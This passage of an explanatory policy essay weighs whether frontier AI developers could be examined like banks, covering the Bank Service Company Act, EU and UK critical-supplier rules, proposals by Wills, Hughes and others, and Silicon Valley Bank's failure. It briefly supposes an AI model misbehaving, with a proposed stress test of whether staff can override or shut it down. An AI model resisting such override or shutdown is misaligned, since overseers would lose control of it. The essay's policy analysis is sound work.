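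The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. Screening payments for fraud is arguably statistical, and drafting letters to customers is clerical, so the Act could well cover an AI developer that sells these services to a bank. No agency is publicly known to have used the Act to examine OpenAI or Anthropic.

If a bank's payment agent, running on an outside developer's model, sent customers' money to the wrong accounts, examiners could get the agent's instructions, permissions and logs from the bank. They could probably ask the developer how it ran the model for the bank and whether it had recently changed the model. To get training records, the examiners would argue that they could have examined the training if the bank had built the model itself. The developer would answer that its service is running the model, not building it. The developer's reading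 of the Act is probably better, because the Act covers the performance of the service, not all of the supplier's affairs.

Neither reading covers a research model that no bank uses. The developer of an open model that a bank downloads and runs on its own machines is very probably not covered either, because the developer performs no service for the bank.

Contracts may provide more access. The National Law Review suggests that banks include audit rights and cooperation with investigations in their agreements with AI suppliers. A very large bank might persuade a frontier developer to accept such terms, but a small one would have little chance.

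The EU and the UK supervise important suppliers more directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, European supervisors can designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, demand information from them and inspect them. A supplier that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

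In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and financial regulators can then investigate them. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. Both systems exist to keep financial services running, so a supervisor who wanted a developer's scoring rules would have to connect those rules to that aim.

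### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

The most developed proposal is Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees, observe meetings and track unreleased models. They could also delay a release or require changes.

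His proposal would cover the unreleased models and training runs that most current laws either do not cover or only arguably cover. It does not mention weights or checkpoints, but supervisors who can withhold permission to train have strong leverage when they ask for access.

Physical presence is probably the least important part of bank-style examination for AI companies, because an examiner at OpenAI's offices without access to its systems would learn very little about a training run. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that supervisors mainly need wide rights to information, continuous monitoring and deep knowledge of each company.

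*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, quotes an opinion article by two Wharton professors who want industry fees to fund an AI supervisor with expert staff shielded from daily political pressure. The blogger objects that government officials leak secrets and cannot keep out Chinese spies. The OCC's email breach partly supports that objection, but it is a better argument for leaving weights on the developer's machines than for refusing supervision.

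Hughes and Peter Conti-Brown of Wharton also want stress tests for AI companies, modelled on those for large banks. *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presents Conti-Brown's case. In Hughes's version, a developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system in a scenario they had not seen beforehand. This would test the developer's control over a model but would not explain how the model learned to misbehave.

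A rival proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most US stockbrokers must join. Its members fund it, and a federal agency oversees it. According to Lawfare, Google and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have proposed AI versions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and bar those who refuse, so an AI version could have real investigative power if membership were compulsory.

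*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues only that examiners already have some tools for checking the AI that *banks* use, a more modest claim than the title might suggest.

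### What banks get in return

A bank accepts examination in exchange for a charter to operate and insurance on its customers' deposits. The government also has money at stake if an insured bank fails. AI developers have no comparable licence or government guarantee, so courts probably wouldn't treat them as a closely regulated industry.

The licence created by Wills's ban would give developers only a freedom they already had, though Congress could add a new benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued in June 2026 that the US government's voluntary testing programme was already a licensing system in practice, with no published requirements. If so, developers already depend on official permission, but without the defined powers and confidentiality rules that come with a bank charter.

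The banking agencies also have trained staff and a steady income. Under the U.S. Code, fees from banks fund the OCC's work, and the Comptroller can set salaries outside the normal federal scales. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, depends on the EU budget for new posts. A former White House official wrote in Hyperdimensional that they knew nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI. Even with good pay, a new AI regulator would take years to match the banking agencies' expertise.

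Routine access would help most with the preservation problem. Before anyone knew that the records mattered, a resident examiner could note which checkpoints existed and how each environment was scored. Annual visits would help much less, since a developer might create and delete a checkpoint between them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The authorities took extraordinary measures over the following weekend to stop the panic from spreading (Tarullo, 2026).

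In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in place. This lowered its measured exposure to interest rates but not its actual exposure. Supervisors had the evidence and issued a formal finding about the modelling in November, four months before the bank failed, but they did not make it fix the problem in time.

Critics can reasonably conclude that access alone does not make a company safer. Wills and Hughes both acknowledge that supervisors can become too deferential to the companies they oversee. Governments can also narrow what supervisors examine. The OCC, for example, counts removing reputation risk from its examinations among its recent achievements.

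The Silicon Valley Bank case is much better evidence that examination helps find the causes of a failure than that it prevents one. The Federal Reserve already held many of the bank's records and published its review seven weeks after the bank failed. The review established when the bank had changed its risk model, why the change was poorly supported and what supervisors had known. A similar review of an AI incident could cover documents and decisions as quickly, but tracing the AI's behaviour to its training would take longer because examiners would also have to run the model's checkpoints.
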